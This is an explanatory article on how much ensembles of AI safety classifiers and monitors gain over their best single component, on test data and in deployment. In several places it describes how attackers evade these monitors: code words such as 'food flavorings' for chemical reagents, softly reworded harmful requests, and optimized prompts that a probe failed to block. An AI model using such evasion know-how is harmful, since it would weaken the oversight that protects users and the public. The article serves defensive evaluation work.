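# How much safety classifier ensembles gain on test data and on real traffic

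## What a classifier ensemble is and how its gain is measured

A safety classifier is a model that scores a prompt, a response or a whole exchange for harmfulness. AI developers run safety classifiers alongside their chatbots because some users can get around a chatbot's training to refuse harmful requests. When a score passes a chosen limit, the system flags the exchange and may block the answer, send the case to a stronger check or store it for a human reviewer. Researchers often call a classifier a monitor when it is used on a running system. An ensemble combines the outputs of two or more classifiers, called its components, into one decision.

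*Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a post by Anthropic, which develops the Claude chatbots, gives two cases that such a classifier must tell apart. Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the group that the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most strictly. In an ordinary exchange, a student asks why a reaction gives off heat and the model explains. In a harmful one, a user who claims to be writing a novel asks how a character would make a nerve agent, and the model supplies working steps. Both exchanges contain many chemistry terms, so a classifier can't separate them by vocabulary alone.

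### Probes and external classifiers

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). A probe is a small classifier that reads these activations inside the model it protects. Its core can be as simple as a weighted sum. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, take the activations from one middle layer of Google's Gemini model and flag a prompt when

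σ(f(X) + b) > τ.

Here X stands for the activations, f for a function fitted to labelled examples, b for a constant, σ for a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and τ for the threshold. The protected model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter model needs about 8 billion.

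An external classifier is a separate language model that reads the text of the exchange but has no access to the protected model's activations. Developers can fine-tune it by training it further on labelled examples, or they can prompt a general-purpose model with the text and a set of instructions and use its answer as the verdict. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared both kinds with probes in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*.

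What an external classifier can detect also depends on the text it receives. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who got a model to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings". The response then looks like a text about flavourings to a classifier that reads nothing else. An exchange classifier also reads the prompt, where the attacker set up the code words. The reason to combine a probe with an external classifier is that the two may fail on different exchanges.

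### Ways of combining components

The same component scores can lead to opposite decisions under different combination rules. Suppose a user asks, deep inside a long piece of fiction, for what may be a recipe for a toxic gas. A probe scores the exchange 0.85, external classifier A scores it 0.40, and external classifier B scores it 0.35. Used alone, each component flags an exchange that it scores above 0.5.

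Averaging the scores gives 0.53, and the ensemble flags the exchange. Designers can also weight the components unequally, or average the logits (the logarithms of the odds), as Cunningham and colleagues do, so that very confident scores count for more. Either way, the scores need comparable scales. If one classifier gives nearly everything a score close to 0 or 1 and another spreads its scores around the middle, the first mostly determines a plain average. Averaging ranks avoids this problem by replacing each score with its position among the scores that the same classifier assigns to harmless prompts.

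Under majority voting, each component contributes a yes-or-no vote. Only one of the three, the probe, votes to flag the exchange, so the exchange passes. The probe's high score has no more effect than a score of 0.51 would.

An any-flag rule flags the exchange because the probe does. This rule is equivalent to using the highest score, which is how *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) combines probes that each detect one type of harm. A rule that requires every component to flag the exchange uses the lowest score, 0.35, and lets the exchange through.

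In a cascade, a classifier that takes little compute runs first and determines which cases go to a second one that takes more. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the probe's score. The exchange passes if the score is below the lower threshold, the system flags it if the score is above the upper one, and the external classifier decides the cases in between. With thresholds at 0.2 and 0.9, the example goes to classifier A, which scores it 0.40, so it passes. McKenzie and colleagues average the two scores for the cases they send on, which here gives 0.63 and a flag. Classifier B never runs, and A doesn't run on most traffic.

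A false alarm at the first stage of a cascade uses some computing time but does not inconvenience the user, so designers can let the first stage flag generously. If the cascade flags an input only when the first stage escalates it and the second classifier then flags it, the cascade works as an all-must-agree rule that uses less computation. It cannot catch anything that the first stage lets through.

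### Recall, false positives and the threshold

Take 10,000 invented exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, and one classifier:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 99 | 179 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,801 | 9,821 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of cases that are harmful, here 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the classifier flags, 80 out of 100, or 80%. The 20 it doesn't flag are misses. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. The flag rate is the share of all cases that it flags, 179 out of 10,000, or 1.79%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, 80 out of 179, or about 45%.

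Precision and flag rate depend heavily on prevalence. If the same classifier is run on 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless exchanges of the same kinds as before, its recall and false positive rate stay the same, but its precision rises to almost 99%. High precision on a balanced test set is therefore a poor guide to precision on traffic where harm is rare.

A classifier flags an input when its score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. Choosing a combination rule involves a similar tradeoff. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), which classifies speakers at city council meetings rather than unsafe content, the highest precision (0.930) came from a pair of classifiers that both had to agree, and the highest recall (0.854) came from a pair in which a positive result from either was enough.

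Many papers also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It needs no threshold, which makes it convenient but easy to misread. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tested WildGuard, an open external classifier, on 647 harmful requests in indirect wording. WildGuard's AUROC was 0.96, but it flagged only 54% of the harmful requests at a 1% false positive rate.

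Researchers need a large pool of harmless prompts to set a threshold at a given false positive rate, and they often draw it from WildChat, a public log of real chatbot conversations. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built WildChat by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their chats, and gathered about a million conversations between April 2023 and May 2024. Karne sets each threshold at the score that 1% of 10,000 WildChat prompts exceed, while Cunningham and colleagues use 0.1%.

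The log contains some harmful content. Zhao and colleagues ran two toxicity classifiers over it. Detoxify flagged 8.12% of user turns and OpenAI's Moderation tool flagged 6.05%. At least one of them flagged 10.46%, and both flagged only 3.73%. Manual checks showed that most turns flagged by only one tool were toxic. A flag rate on raw WildChat therefore includes some correct flags and is not exactly a false positive rate. Karne removed the conversations marked as toxic before setting thresholds. The gap between the two rates is probably smaller for a classifier that detects only weapons content, since 88.51% of the toxic user turns that Moderation found were sexual.

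The choice of log also affects the results. Karne's WildChat thresholds, meant to flag 1%, flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of harmless prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public chat log. The version of WildChat can matter as well. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes of apparently non-conversational activity late in the larger WildChat-4.8M and dropped everything from September 2024 onwards.

### The ensemble gain

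The ensemble gain is the ensemble's performance minus that of its best single component, measured on the same cases and at the same false positive rate. Comparing with the average or weakest component would make almost any ensemble look good. An ensemble with zero gain can still be useful, since a cascade may match its best component with a fraction of the compute, but that saving must be measured separately.

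An ensemble's measured gain over its best component depends on which data are used to pick that component. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, combined language models by majority vote on multiple-choice questions and compared each vote with the strongest model in its set. When Kim picked the strongest model on the test questions, the vote won in 9.98% of three-model sets. When Kim picked it on one half of the questions and tested on the other, the vote won in 18.71%. Picking on the test questions inflates the single model's score, because a model can rank first partly by luck. Tuning an ensemble's weights on the test questions biases the comparison in the ensemble's favor.

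The requirement of an equal false positive rate matters most for any-flag rules. Adding a component to such a rule can never lower recall or the number of false positives, because every earlier flag stands. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) puts the combined false positive rate between the largest single rate and the sum of the rates, so two classifiers at 1% each have a combined rate between 1% and 2%. The paper's best any-flag pair detected 48 of 49 test cases, against 46 for its best single classifier, but the thresholds were left unchanged, so the paper calls its result an upper bound.

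Karne made the missing comparison on 344 harmful requests that the protected model, Gemma-4-31B-IT, refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly. The best single monitor was gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model that checks text against a written policy. WildGuard was the best monitor to pair with it under the any-flag rule.

| Arrangement | False positive rate | Misses out of 344 |
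|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard alone | 1% | 153 |
| Either one flags, thresholds unchanged | 1.8% | 108 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard alone, lower threshold | 1.8% | 116 |
| Either one flags, thresholds tightened | 1% | 163 |
| Average of the two, as ranks | 1% | 133 |

Adding the second classifier cuts misses from 153 to 108, but most of that gain comes from allowing more harmless prompts to be flagged. The single classifier misses only 116 when it is also allowed to flag 1.8% of harmless prompts, so 37 of the 45 extra catches come from the looser limit and 8 from the second classifier. Limiting the pair to flagging 1% of harmless prompts requires raising both thresholds, so each classifier misses some cases it used to catch. The pair then misses 163, 10 more than the single classifier at the same limit.

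None of Karne's 21 any-flag pairs beat the best single monitor at 1%. Averaging beat it for one pair, the one in the table, by 20 requests, or about 6 percentage points of recall. This is a real measurement of an ensemble gain, but an uncertain one, because it is the best of 21 results and gpt-oss-safeguard's scores cluster so close to 1 that numerical noise determines some of its verdicts. The requests were also chosen to be hard, so the gain might differ on other harmful requests.

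Comparing classifiers at their published thresholds, rather than at matched settings, mixes up the quality of a classifier with the position of its threshold. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), Latent Guard, a monitor that works on activations, performed close to chance on disguised prompts at its published threshold. Depending on the protected model, it either passed too many harmful prompts or flagged too many harmless ones.

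### Four kinds of test data

Researchers measure ensembles on four kinds of data, and what they can compute depends on the labels.

Stored attacks are a fixed collection of harmful prompts or exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues use about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, in which people try to break a system's safeguards. Each item has a label or grade for harm. Researchers can test every component and ensemble on the same items, but they have to measure the false positive rate on another dataset. Many datasets label only the prompt, and *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) points out that a prompt labeled malicious may still receive a safe answer.

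In live human red-teaming, people attack a running system and change tactics as they learn what gets through. The answers they obtain are graded, and the grades serve as labels. In Cunningham and colleagues' programme, attackers looked for one strategy that would work on eight target questions, and language models graded the answers against rubrics. Because attackers adapt to the system they face, measuring an ensemble's gain this way requires a separate round of red-teaming against each component.

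Other tests mix real harmless prompts with manufactured attacks, as Karne does with WildChat prompts and benchmark requests. Researchers usually label these items by origin, so anything taken from the filtered log counts as harmless and anything written or generated as an attack counts as harmful. They can then measure both recall and the false positive rate on the same test, at whatever prevalence of harmful items they choose.

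Deployment traffic consists of the exchanges that real users have with a deployed system, and it arrives without labels. A developer can run a classifier on it in shadow deployment, recording the decisions without acting on them, but this gives a flag rate and no recall. The developer can also label a sample afterwards, as Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) did in *ToxicChat*, a toxicity benchmark built from real user queries to an open-source chatbot. This works when harm is fairly common. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 10,000 will contain about one case from which to estimate recall.

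## When probability theory predicts a gain from combining classifiers

Combining two classifiers that miss the same attacks catches no more attacks than using either one alone. In *Ensemble Methods in Machine Learning*, Dietterich (2000) stated that an ensemble is more accurate than any of its members if the members do better than random guessing and make different errors on new cases. His example is a majority vote among 21 classifiers, each wrong on 30% of cases. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on only about 2.6% of cases. If each classifier is wrong on more than half of all cases, voting increases the error rate.

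### Two classifiers under an any-flag rule

Suppose two safety classifiers each miss 10% of attacks, and the system flags whatever either of them flags. An attack gets through only if both miss it. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact probability:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. It is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when both classifiers miss exactly the same attacks. With both miss rates at 0.1, the square root comes to 0.09:

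- ρ = 0: 0.01 + 0 × 0.09 = 0.01, or 1%
- ρ = 0.5: 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%

A correlation of 0.5 therefore takes away half of the improvement that independence would have given.

The same formula applies to false positives. If each classifier flags 1% of harmless exchanges and their false alarms are independent, the pair flags 1.99%. If the false alarms have a correlation of 0.5, both classifiers flag the same 0.5% of harmless exchanges, so the pair flags only about 1.5%. Under an any-flag rule, the ideal second classifier misses different attacks from the first but raises false alarms on the same harmless exchanges.

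A low ρ can be misleading because, as Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, ρ cannot reach 1 unless the two classifiers have equal miss rates. If one classifier misses 10% of attacks and a weaker one misses 40%, including all those the stronger one misses, then adding the weaker classifier under an any-flag rule catches no additional attacks, yet ρ is only 0.41.

The formula also assumes that both components receive the same input. Defenses that run in sequence can break this assumption, because one may rewrite the prompt before the next receives it. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven defenses around Vicuna-7B, a small open chatbot. They estimated from measurements of each defense alone that the full stack would refuse 60% of harmless prompts, but it refused 83%.

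### The gain from averaging two scores

Calculating the gain from averaging starts with rescaling each classifier's scores so that harmless exchanges have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The calculation assumes that harmful exchanges have mean d and the same standard deviation, and that scores in both groups follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). The separation, d, is the distance between the two groups' means in standard deviations.

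Suppose the scores of two equally good classifiers have correlation r within each group, harmful and harmless exchanges. The correlation has to be measured within each group, since any two decent classifiers correlate strongly over both groups together simply because they both score harmful exchanges higher.

The average of the two scores still has mean 0 for harmless exchanges and mean d for harmful ones. Its variance is

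(1 + 1 + 2r)/4 = (1 + r)/2

so the standard deviation shrinks to √((1 + r)/2) while the distance between the means stays the same. Measured in the new, smaller standard deviations, the separation is

d × √(2/(1 + r))

We can convert this into recall for a classifier that has 90% recall at a 0.1% false positive rate. Its threshold is 3.09 standard deviations above the harmless mean and 1.28 below the harmful mean, so d is 4.37. With r = 0.8, d grows to 4.61. That puts the harmful mean 1.52 above the threshold and raises recall to about 93.5%. The same calculation gives the other rows.

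| Correlation r | Separation grows by a factor of | Recall at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 90% |
| 0.8 | 1.05 | 93.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 97.5% |
| 0.3 | 1.24 | 99.0% |
| 0 | 1.41 | 99.9% |

This table uses the correlation between the classifiers' scores, not between their misses. The score correlation is usually higher. When both classifiers miss 10% of attacks, for example, a score correlation of 0.5 produces a miss correlation of about 0.25.

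Each additional classifier of the same kind helps less. The variance of an average of L scores is (1 + (L − 1)r)/L, which never falls below r. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, quote a result by Tumer and Ghosh in which the same factor multiplies a classifier's avoidable error, but note that its derivation needs independence assumptions that real classifiers violate. At r = 0.8, averaging an unlimited number of classifiers would raise recall from 90% to about 96.4%, which is less than two classifiers with r = 0.3 would achieve.

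### Weaker components and the choice of weights

Components are rarely equally good. Let the weaker classifier's separation be a fraction k of the stronger one's. Under equal weighting the distance between the means is now (1 + k)d/2, and the standard deviation is the same as before. The average has a larger separation than the stronger classifier alone only if

k > √(2(1 + r)) − 1

For a combination to outperform the stronger classifier when their scores are uncorrelated, the weaker classifier needs at least 0.41 times the stronger one's separation. This threshold rises to 0.61 at a correlation of r = 0.3 and to 0.90 at r = 0.8.

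A weaker classifier with k = 0.8 has about 66% recall on its own at a 0.1% false positive rate. If its scores have a correlation of 0.3 with those of the 90% classifier, the plain average of the two has about 96% recall. If the correlation is 0.8, the average has only about 85.5% recall, and the developer would do better to use the 90% classifier alone.

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994) showed in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* that an ensemble's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus their disagreement, which is the average squared distance of the members from the ensemble's output. Suppose the right answer is 1 and two members predict 0.6 and 0.9. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085. The ensemble predicts 0.75, and each member is 0.15 away from that, so the disagreement is 0.0225. The ensemble's error is therefore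 0.085 − 0.0225 = 0.0625. This is lower than the members' average error, as the identity guarantees, but about six times the error of the better member. The identity also applies to squared error in predicting numbers, not to recall at a fixed false positive rate.

Ideal weights remove the danger. In the normal model they are proportional to 1 − rk for the stronger classifier and k − r for the weaker one, and they multiply the separation by

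√(1 + (k − r)²/(1 − r²))

This is never below 1, because giving the weaker classifier a weight of zero leaves just the stronger one. Krogh and Vedelsby found that an ensemble member can be so poor, or so closely correlated with the rest, that its ideal weight is zero. That is the case in the example with k = 0.8 and r = 0.8. When k is smaller than r, the ideal weight is negative, and subtracting the weaker score removes noise that both classifiers share.

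Developers have to estimate k and r from labelled examples. Suppose two classifiers are equally good and the true r is 0.8, but a small sample gives estimates of 0.9 for k and 0.95 for r. The formula gives weights of about 1.53 and −0.53, and recall falls to about 76%, below the 90% that either classifier reaches alone. A small error in the estimates changes the weights more when the correlation is stronger. Forbidding negative weights would have prevented the loss here, because the second classifier would have received a weight of zero.

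Krogh and Vedelsby measured how much error is added by estimating the weights in a small experiment where five neural networks learned a square wave from 200 examples. Weights estimated from held-out examples gave a lower error than equal weights, but not as low as weights computed from the exactly known errors. Estimating weights is therefore often worthwhile, but estimated weights lack the guarantee that ideal weights have.

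### Why a cascade has a ceiling

In a cascade, the second classifier never checks attacks that the first stage misses, so the cascade's recall cannot exceed the share of attacks that the first stage flags or escalates, however good the second classifier is.

An attack might score 0.10 on a probe and 0.99 on an external classifier. Averaging the logits gives a combined score of 0.77, which is enough for a flag at a threshold of 0.5. A cascade that escalates only probe scores above 0.2 lets the attack through. Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade of this kind, which averages the logits of the probe and the external classifier when the probe score is above a set threshold and otherwise uses the probe score alone.

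In the normal model, the ceiling lowers recall only slightly. A classifier with 90% recall at a 0.1% false positive rate would catch 99.9% of attacks if it could escalate 10% of harmless exchanges, roughly the share of traffic that an earlier two-stage cascade by Cunningham and colleagues escalated. The ceiling matters more if some attacks score like ordinary harmless prompts, because no practical escalation threshold catches those. Alotaibi and Ahmed produced such attacks with an automated search. Their middle-layer probe separated plain harmful requests from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.93, but it blocked none of the optimized prompts. As the first stage of a cascade with the same threshold, it would have escalated none of them.

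Correlation has the opposite effect on a cascade that flags an exchange only when both stages flag it. If each stage misses 10% of attacks, the cascade misses 19% when the misses are independent, but 14.5% when their correlation is 0.5, because more of the misses coincide. Correlation also raises the false positive rate. If each stage flags 1% of harmless exchanges, the cascade flags 0.01% of them when the false alarms are independent, but about 0.5% when their correlation is 0.5.

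### Measured correlations between models' errors

Only measurement can show whether a real pair of classifiers is closer to r = 0.3 or r = 0.8. Most recent measurements come from language models that grade text or answer exam questions, so they apply to safety classifiers only by analogy.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. He took the majority answer of 100 human annotators as the truth for each of 1,000 items. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, with pairs ranging from 0.16 to 0.60. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Kohli summarizes such a panel by its effective number of independent votes,

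n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ̄)

where n is the number of models and ρ̄ the average error correlation. This is the averaging factor from above turned upside down. For the nine models it comes to 2.2.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, well above the average model's 67.5% but about the same as the best model's 71.8%. On a second dataset of the same kind, the vote scored 77.7% and the best model 84.2%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also found that, with 15 models, a majority vote scored lower than the best single model, at 84.3% compared with 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but voting provides no way to identify which model is right.

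However, an ensemble with a small effective number can still outperform its best member. *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels products for online shops, used 21 judges with an average error correlation of 0.36, equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, and the panel outperformed every individual judge. The effective number depends only on the correlation, but the gain over the best member also depends on how much better that member is than the others, as the condition on k shows.

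Choosing components from different developers seems to help somewhat. In *SynthAVE*, the error correlation was 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which estimated that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, found that model family, prompt style and training seed did not simply explain the shared errors. More accurate models may also gain less from being combined. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared answers to multiple-choice questions from 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard (13% expected by chance) and 60% on the second (33% by chance). This agreement was stronger between more accurate models, even after controlling for shared developers and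 architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports a similar trend as capability rises.

These agreement rates do not apply directly to safety classifiers. A classifier that only flags or passes can be wrong in just one way on a given exchange, so two classifiers that are both wrong always agree. The gain from combining them depends on how often they are wrong on the same exchange.

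In a case closer to this one, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran an attack search against each of their seven defenses, recorded which of 100 harmful requests got through, and correlated these records for all 21 pairs. They also ran the same attack twice on the chatbot with no defense, and the successes of the two runs had a correlation of 0.62. Only five pairs of defenses exceeded this, by at most 0.026, well within the measurement error. The high correlations may therefore reflect which requests are easy to get answered rather than weaknesses that the defenses share. These figures also can't be used in the formula for P(both miss), because each search generated its own prompts and the formula requires both classifiers to read the same prompt.

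Even when measured correctly, the correlation between classifiers' errors does not reliably predict the size of the gain. Kuncheva and Whitaker tested ten measures of diversity, including error correlation. In simulated ensembles whose members had equal accuracy and nearly equal pairwise dependence, every measure had a rank correlation above 0.9 with the gain over the best member. They then trained 14,700 three-classifier ensembles on breast cancer data, and no measure had a rank correlation with the gain above 0.47.

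In one of their constructed examples, three classifiers are each right on 18 of 30 cases, with an average error correlation of −0.06. The majority vote is right on only 17. The average correlation is misleading here because two of the classifiers are right on mostly the same cases, while the third is often right where both fail and gets outvoted. All three classifiers meet Dietterich's two requirements, accuracy and diversity, so meeting them does not guarantee a gain.

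### How far the normal model can be trusted

The recall figures for averaging depend on assumptions that real scores may not satisfy, including that the scores are normally distributed. Normality matters most at low false positive rates, where the threshold is far out in the tail of the harmless scores. Many classifiers give scores that cluster near 0 and 1, as gpt-oss-safeguard did in Karne's tests. Rescaling can make each classifier's scores normal, but the average of two classifiers' rescaled scores may still not be normal.

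Harmless prompts that look harmful to both classifiers probably reduce the gain from averaging. Suppose that one harmless prompt in 500, perhaps a piece of chemistry homework, scores three standard deviations higher than other harmless prompts on both classifiers. Averaging does not move these prompts closer to the rest, so the threshold has to stay high to avoid flagging them. If each classifier again has 90% recall at a 0.1% false positive rate, with r = 0.3, averaging raises recall to 97.8% instead of the 99% predicted by the simple model, so the ensemble misses about twice as many attacks as predicted.

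Unequal variance reduces the gain by less. Attacks vary widely in style, so their scores may vary more than those of harmless inputs. If the standard deviation of attack scores is 1.5 instead of 1, averaging raises recall from 90% to 98.1% at r = 0.3 and to 92.8% at r = 0.8.

The assumption of a single correlation is harder to defend. The correlation on harmless exchanges determines how far the threshold can be lowered, and the correlation on harmful ones determines how tightly the attack scores cluster above it. With correlations of 0.8 on harmless exchanges and 0.3 on attacks, recall rises from 90% to 96.3%. With the two values swapped, it rises to 97.6%. The calculation therefore also needs the correlation on harmless exchanges, which is missing when correlation is measured only on attacks, as in the figure Cunningham and colleagues report for their probe and external classifier.

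The correlation between classifiers' misses can also differ between kinds of attack. Suppose 80% of attacks are crude and both classifiers catch all of them, while 20% are subtle and each classifier independently misses half. Each classifier then misses 10% of all attacks, and both miss the same 5%, so ρ = 0.44. Among the subtle attacks alone, the misses are uncorrelated. The 0.44 comes entirely from the mix of crude and subtle attacks, and a collection with a different mix would give a different figure.

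Difficulty seems to explain a widely varying share of the correlation. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured difficulty by how readily the undefended chatbot answered each request. Accounting for it removed 71% of the association between their defenses, excluding pairs that included the guard classifier. Kohli measured difficulty by how much the human annotators disagreed. On his main dataset, it explained only 7% to 14% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent voters would have achieved.

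## Why a gain can change when the data change

An ensemble's gain on a test set can differ from its gain in use, even if its classifiers haven't changed. The difference can come from the mix of attack types, the prevalence of harm, the harmless cases used to set the thresholds, or the number of combinations the developer tried before reporting one. Each of these can make the gain look smaller or larger in use.

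### The mix of attack types

An ensemble's overall recall is the average of its recall on each type of attack, weighted by how common the type is. The same is true of a single component, so the difference between them is also a weighted average:

overall gain = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + …

Here wᵢ is the share of harmful cases of type i, and gᵢ is the gain on that type. Suppose the ensemble catches 20 percentage points more of the disguised attacks than the component, but only 1 point more of the plain requests, because the component already catches nearly all of them. In a test set with 60% disguised attacks and 40% plain requests, the gain is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 1 = 12.4 points. If only 5% of the harmful requests in traffic are disguised, the gain is 0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.95 points.

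The ensemble helps most on disguised attacks, so the gain grows when they make up a larger share of harmful requests. That share may rise if users learn that plain requests fail and stop sending them. If it reached 90%, the gain would be 18.1 points.

The formula compares the ensemble with one fixed component, but the best component can change with the mix. Suppose classifier A catches 90% of disguised attacks and 60% of plain requests, classifier B catches 60% and 90%, and the ensemble catches 90% of both. On either type alone, the ensemble does no better than the best component. On an even mix, A and B each catch 75%, so the ensemble gains 15 points. With 5% disguised attacks, B catches 88.5% and the gain is 1.5 points. An evenly mixed test set therefore favors an ensemble of specialists over any single specialist.

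A developer who knows the mix of types in traffic can reweight the test results for each type to match. This works only if the disguised attacks in the test set resemble those in traffic, which is harder to check. In *Elaboration on Two Points*, Holte (2006) described a way to compare classifiers without knowing how common each class is or the costs of the two kinds of error, by plotting expected cost for every combination of prevalence and error costs. He added that nobody yet knew how to handle shifts within a class, such as a change in what the harmful cases look like.

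### Prevalence and false alarms

Precision follows from the recall R, the false positive rate F and the prevalence π:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of language models, uses this formula to report precision at a stated prevalence instead of the prevalence in its own data. The table below applies the formula to a single classifier and two invented ensembles.

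| | Recall | False positive rate | Precision at 17% prevalence | Precision at 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single classifier | 80% | 1% | 94.2% | 7.4% |
| Ensemble with higher recall | 90% | 1% | 94.9% | 8.3% |
| Ensemble with fewer false alarms | 80% | 0.1% | 99.4% | 44.5% |

Prevalence alone changes neither recall nor the false positive rate, so the higher-recall ensemble gains 10 points of recall at both prevalences.

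Precision changes with prevalence, and so does the precision gained by reducing false alarms. Cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% adds about 5 points of precision at 17% prevalence but 37 points at 0.1%. Among 100,000 exchanges at the lower prevalence, the single classifier flags 80 harmful and 999 harmless ones, while the ensemble flags 80 and 100. A balanced test set would show little of this gain.

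The odds that a flagged case is harmful are π/(1 − π) × R/F, so the classifier with the higher ratio of recall to false positive rate has the higher precision at every prevalence. *HALLMARK* (2026) makes this point about tools that detect invented citations. The tools rank the same at any prevalence, but their precision changes, and one model's precision was only 4.0% when 2% of citations were bad. An ensemble can have a lower ratio than a single detector. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), which tests detectors of AI-generated images, an ensemble had a false positive rate 9.4 times that of a single detector. At 1% prevalence, the ensemble's precision was about 13%, compared with 57% for the single detector.

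*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes the same argument about software that searches computer logs for break-ins. Axelsson assumed an installation with 100,000 events a day, of which 2 are intrusions. A detector that catches both but flags one harmless event in 1,000 raises about 102 alarms, of which only about 2% are right. The false positive rate has to fall to about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of the alarms to be right. At that rate, lowering recall from 100% to 70% reduces precision only from 66% to 58%. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit such systems more than missed intrusions do.

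He acknowledged that he had assumed the event counts. His argument also depends on human operators no longer taking alarms seriously when most are false, and he had to take his evidence for this from research on power stations and factories. The argument applies most directly to safety classifiers whose flags go to human reviewers, and less to the first stage of a cascade.

Developers rarely know how common attacks are in their traffic. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends calculating precision for a range of plausible rates, using a false positive rate estimated from the deployment's own harmless traffic. It also suggests checking only high-stakes decisions, where attacks are more common.

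Low prevalence can change the recall gain indirectly, because it gives developers a reason to choose stricter thresholds. In the normal model from the previous section, with two equally good classifiers and r = 0.3, averaging has these effects:

| False positive rate | Recall of one classifier | Recall of the average | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.0% | 99.9% | 2 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 99.0% | 9 |
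| 0.01% | 74% | 96% | 21 |

Real classifiers may not follow this pattern. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) found that models detected unsafe text more accurately overall when they reasoned before answering. At a 1% false positive rate, however, reasoning cut one fine-tuned classifier's recall from 40.0% to 13.8%. An ensemble that improves results at a loose threshold could likewise worsen them at a strict one.

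### Thresholds on new harmless data

A threshold that flags 0.1% of one set of harmless prompts will usually flag a different share of another set, as Karne's WildChat thresholds did on LMSYS-Chat-1M. The ensemble's false positive rate may also change by more or less than its components' rates.

For the same two classifiers with r = 0.3, if harmless traffic scores 0.3 standard deviations higher than the test prompts on both, each classifier's false positive rate rises from 0.1% to 0.26%. The average of their scores also rises by 0.3, but it varies less than either score, so its false positive rate rises further, to 0.33%. If only one classifier's scores rise, by 0.6, its false positive rate rises to 0.64%, the other's stays at 0.1%, and the average's is again 0.33%.

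A fair comparison therefore requires new thresholds for the components and the ensemble. If both classifiers' scores move by 0.3 and all thresholds are reset to flag 0.1% of the new harmless data, each component's recall falls from 90% to 84% and the ensemble's falls from 99% to 97.5%. The ensemble's gain grows from 9 to about 14 points, although it and both components miss more attacks than before.

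Another problem is that a test set of casual conversations may contain few legitimate specialist questions, such as the chemistry homework in the previous section. Suppose 1% of harmless traffic scores 2.5 standard deviations higher than the rest on each classifier. The two classifiers may give these higher scores to the same questions or to different ones. The next table gives recall after the thresholds are reset to flag 0.1% of harmless exchanges.

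| Harmless data | One classifier | Average of two | Gain in points | Share of misses removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test prompts without specialist questions | 90% | 99% | 9 | 90% |
| Traffic, with different questions scoring high on each | 71% | 98% | 27 | 93% |
| Traffic, with the same questions scoring high on both | 71% | 85% | 14 | 48% |

When one classifier raises a false alarm, averaging the two classifiers' scores lowers the combined score only if the other classifier gives the same input an ordinary score. In traffic, the two classifiers tend to raise false alarms on the same inputs, which cuts the gain from 27 points to 14.

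The 14-point gain is still larger than the 9 points measured on the test prompts. The stricter threshold has lowered the single classifier's recall to 71%, which leaves more attacks for the ensemble to catch. But as a share of the single classifier's misses, the gain has fallen from nine-tenths to about half. Someone could therefore accurately report that the gain grew or that it shrank, depending on which figure they used.

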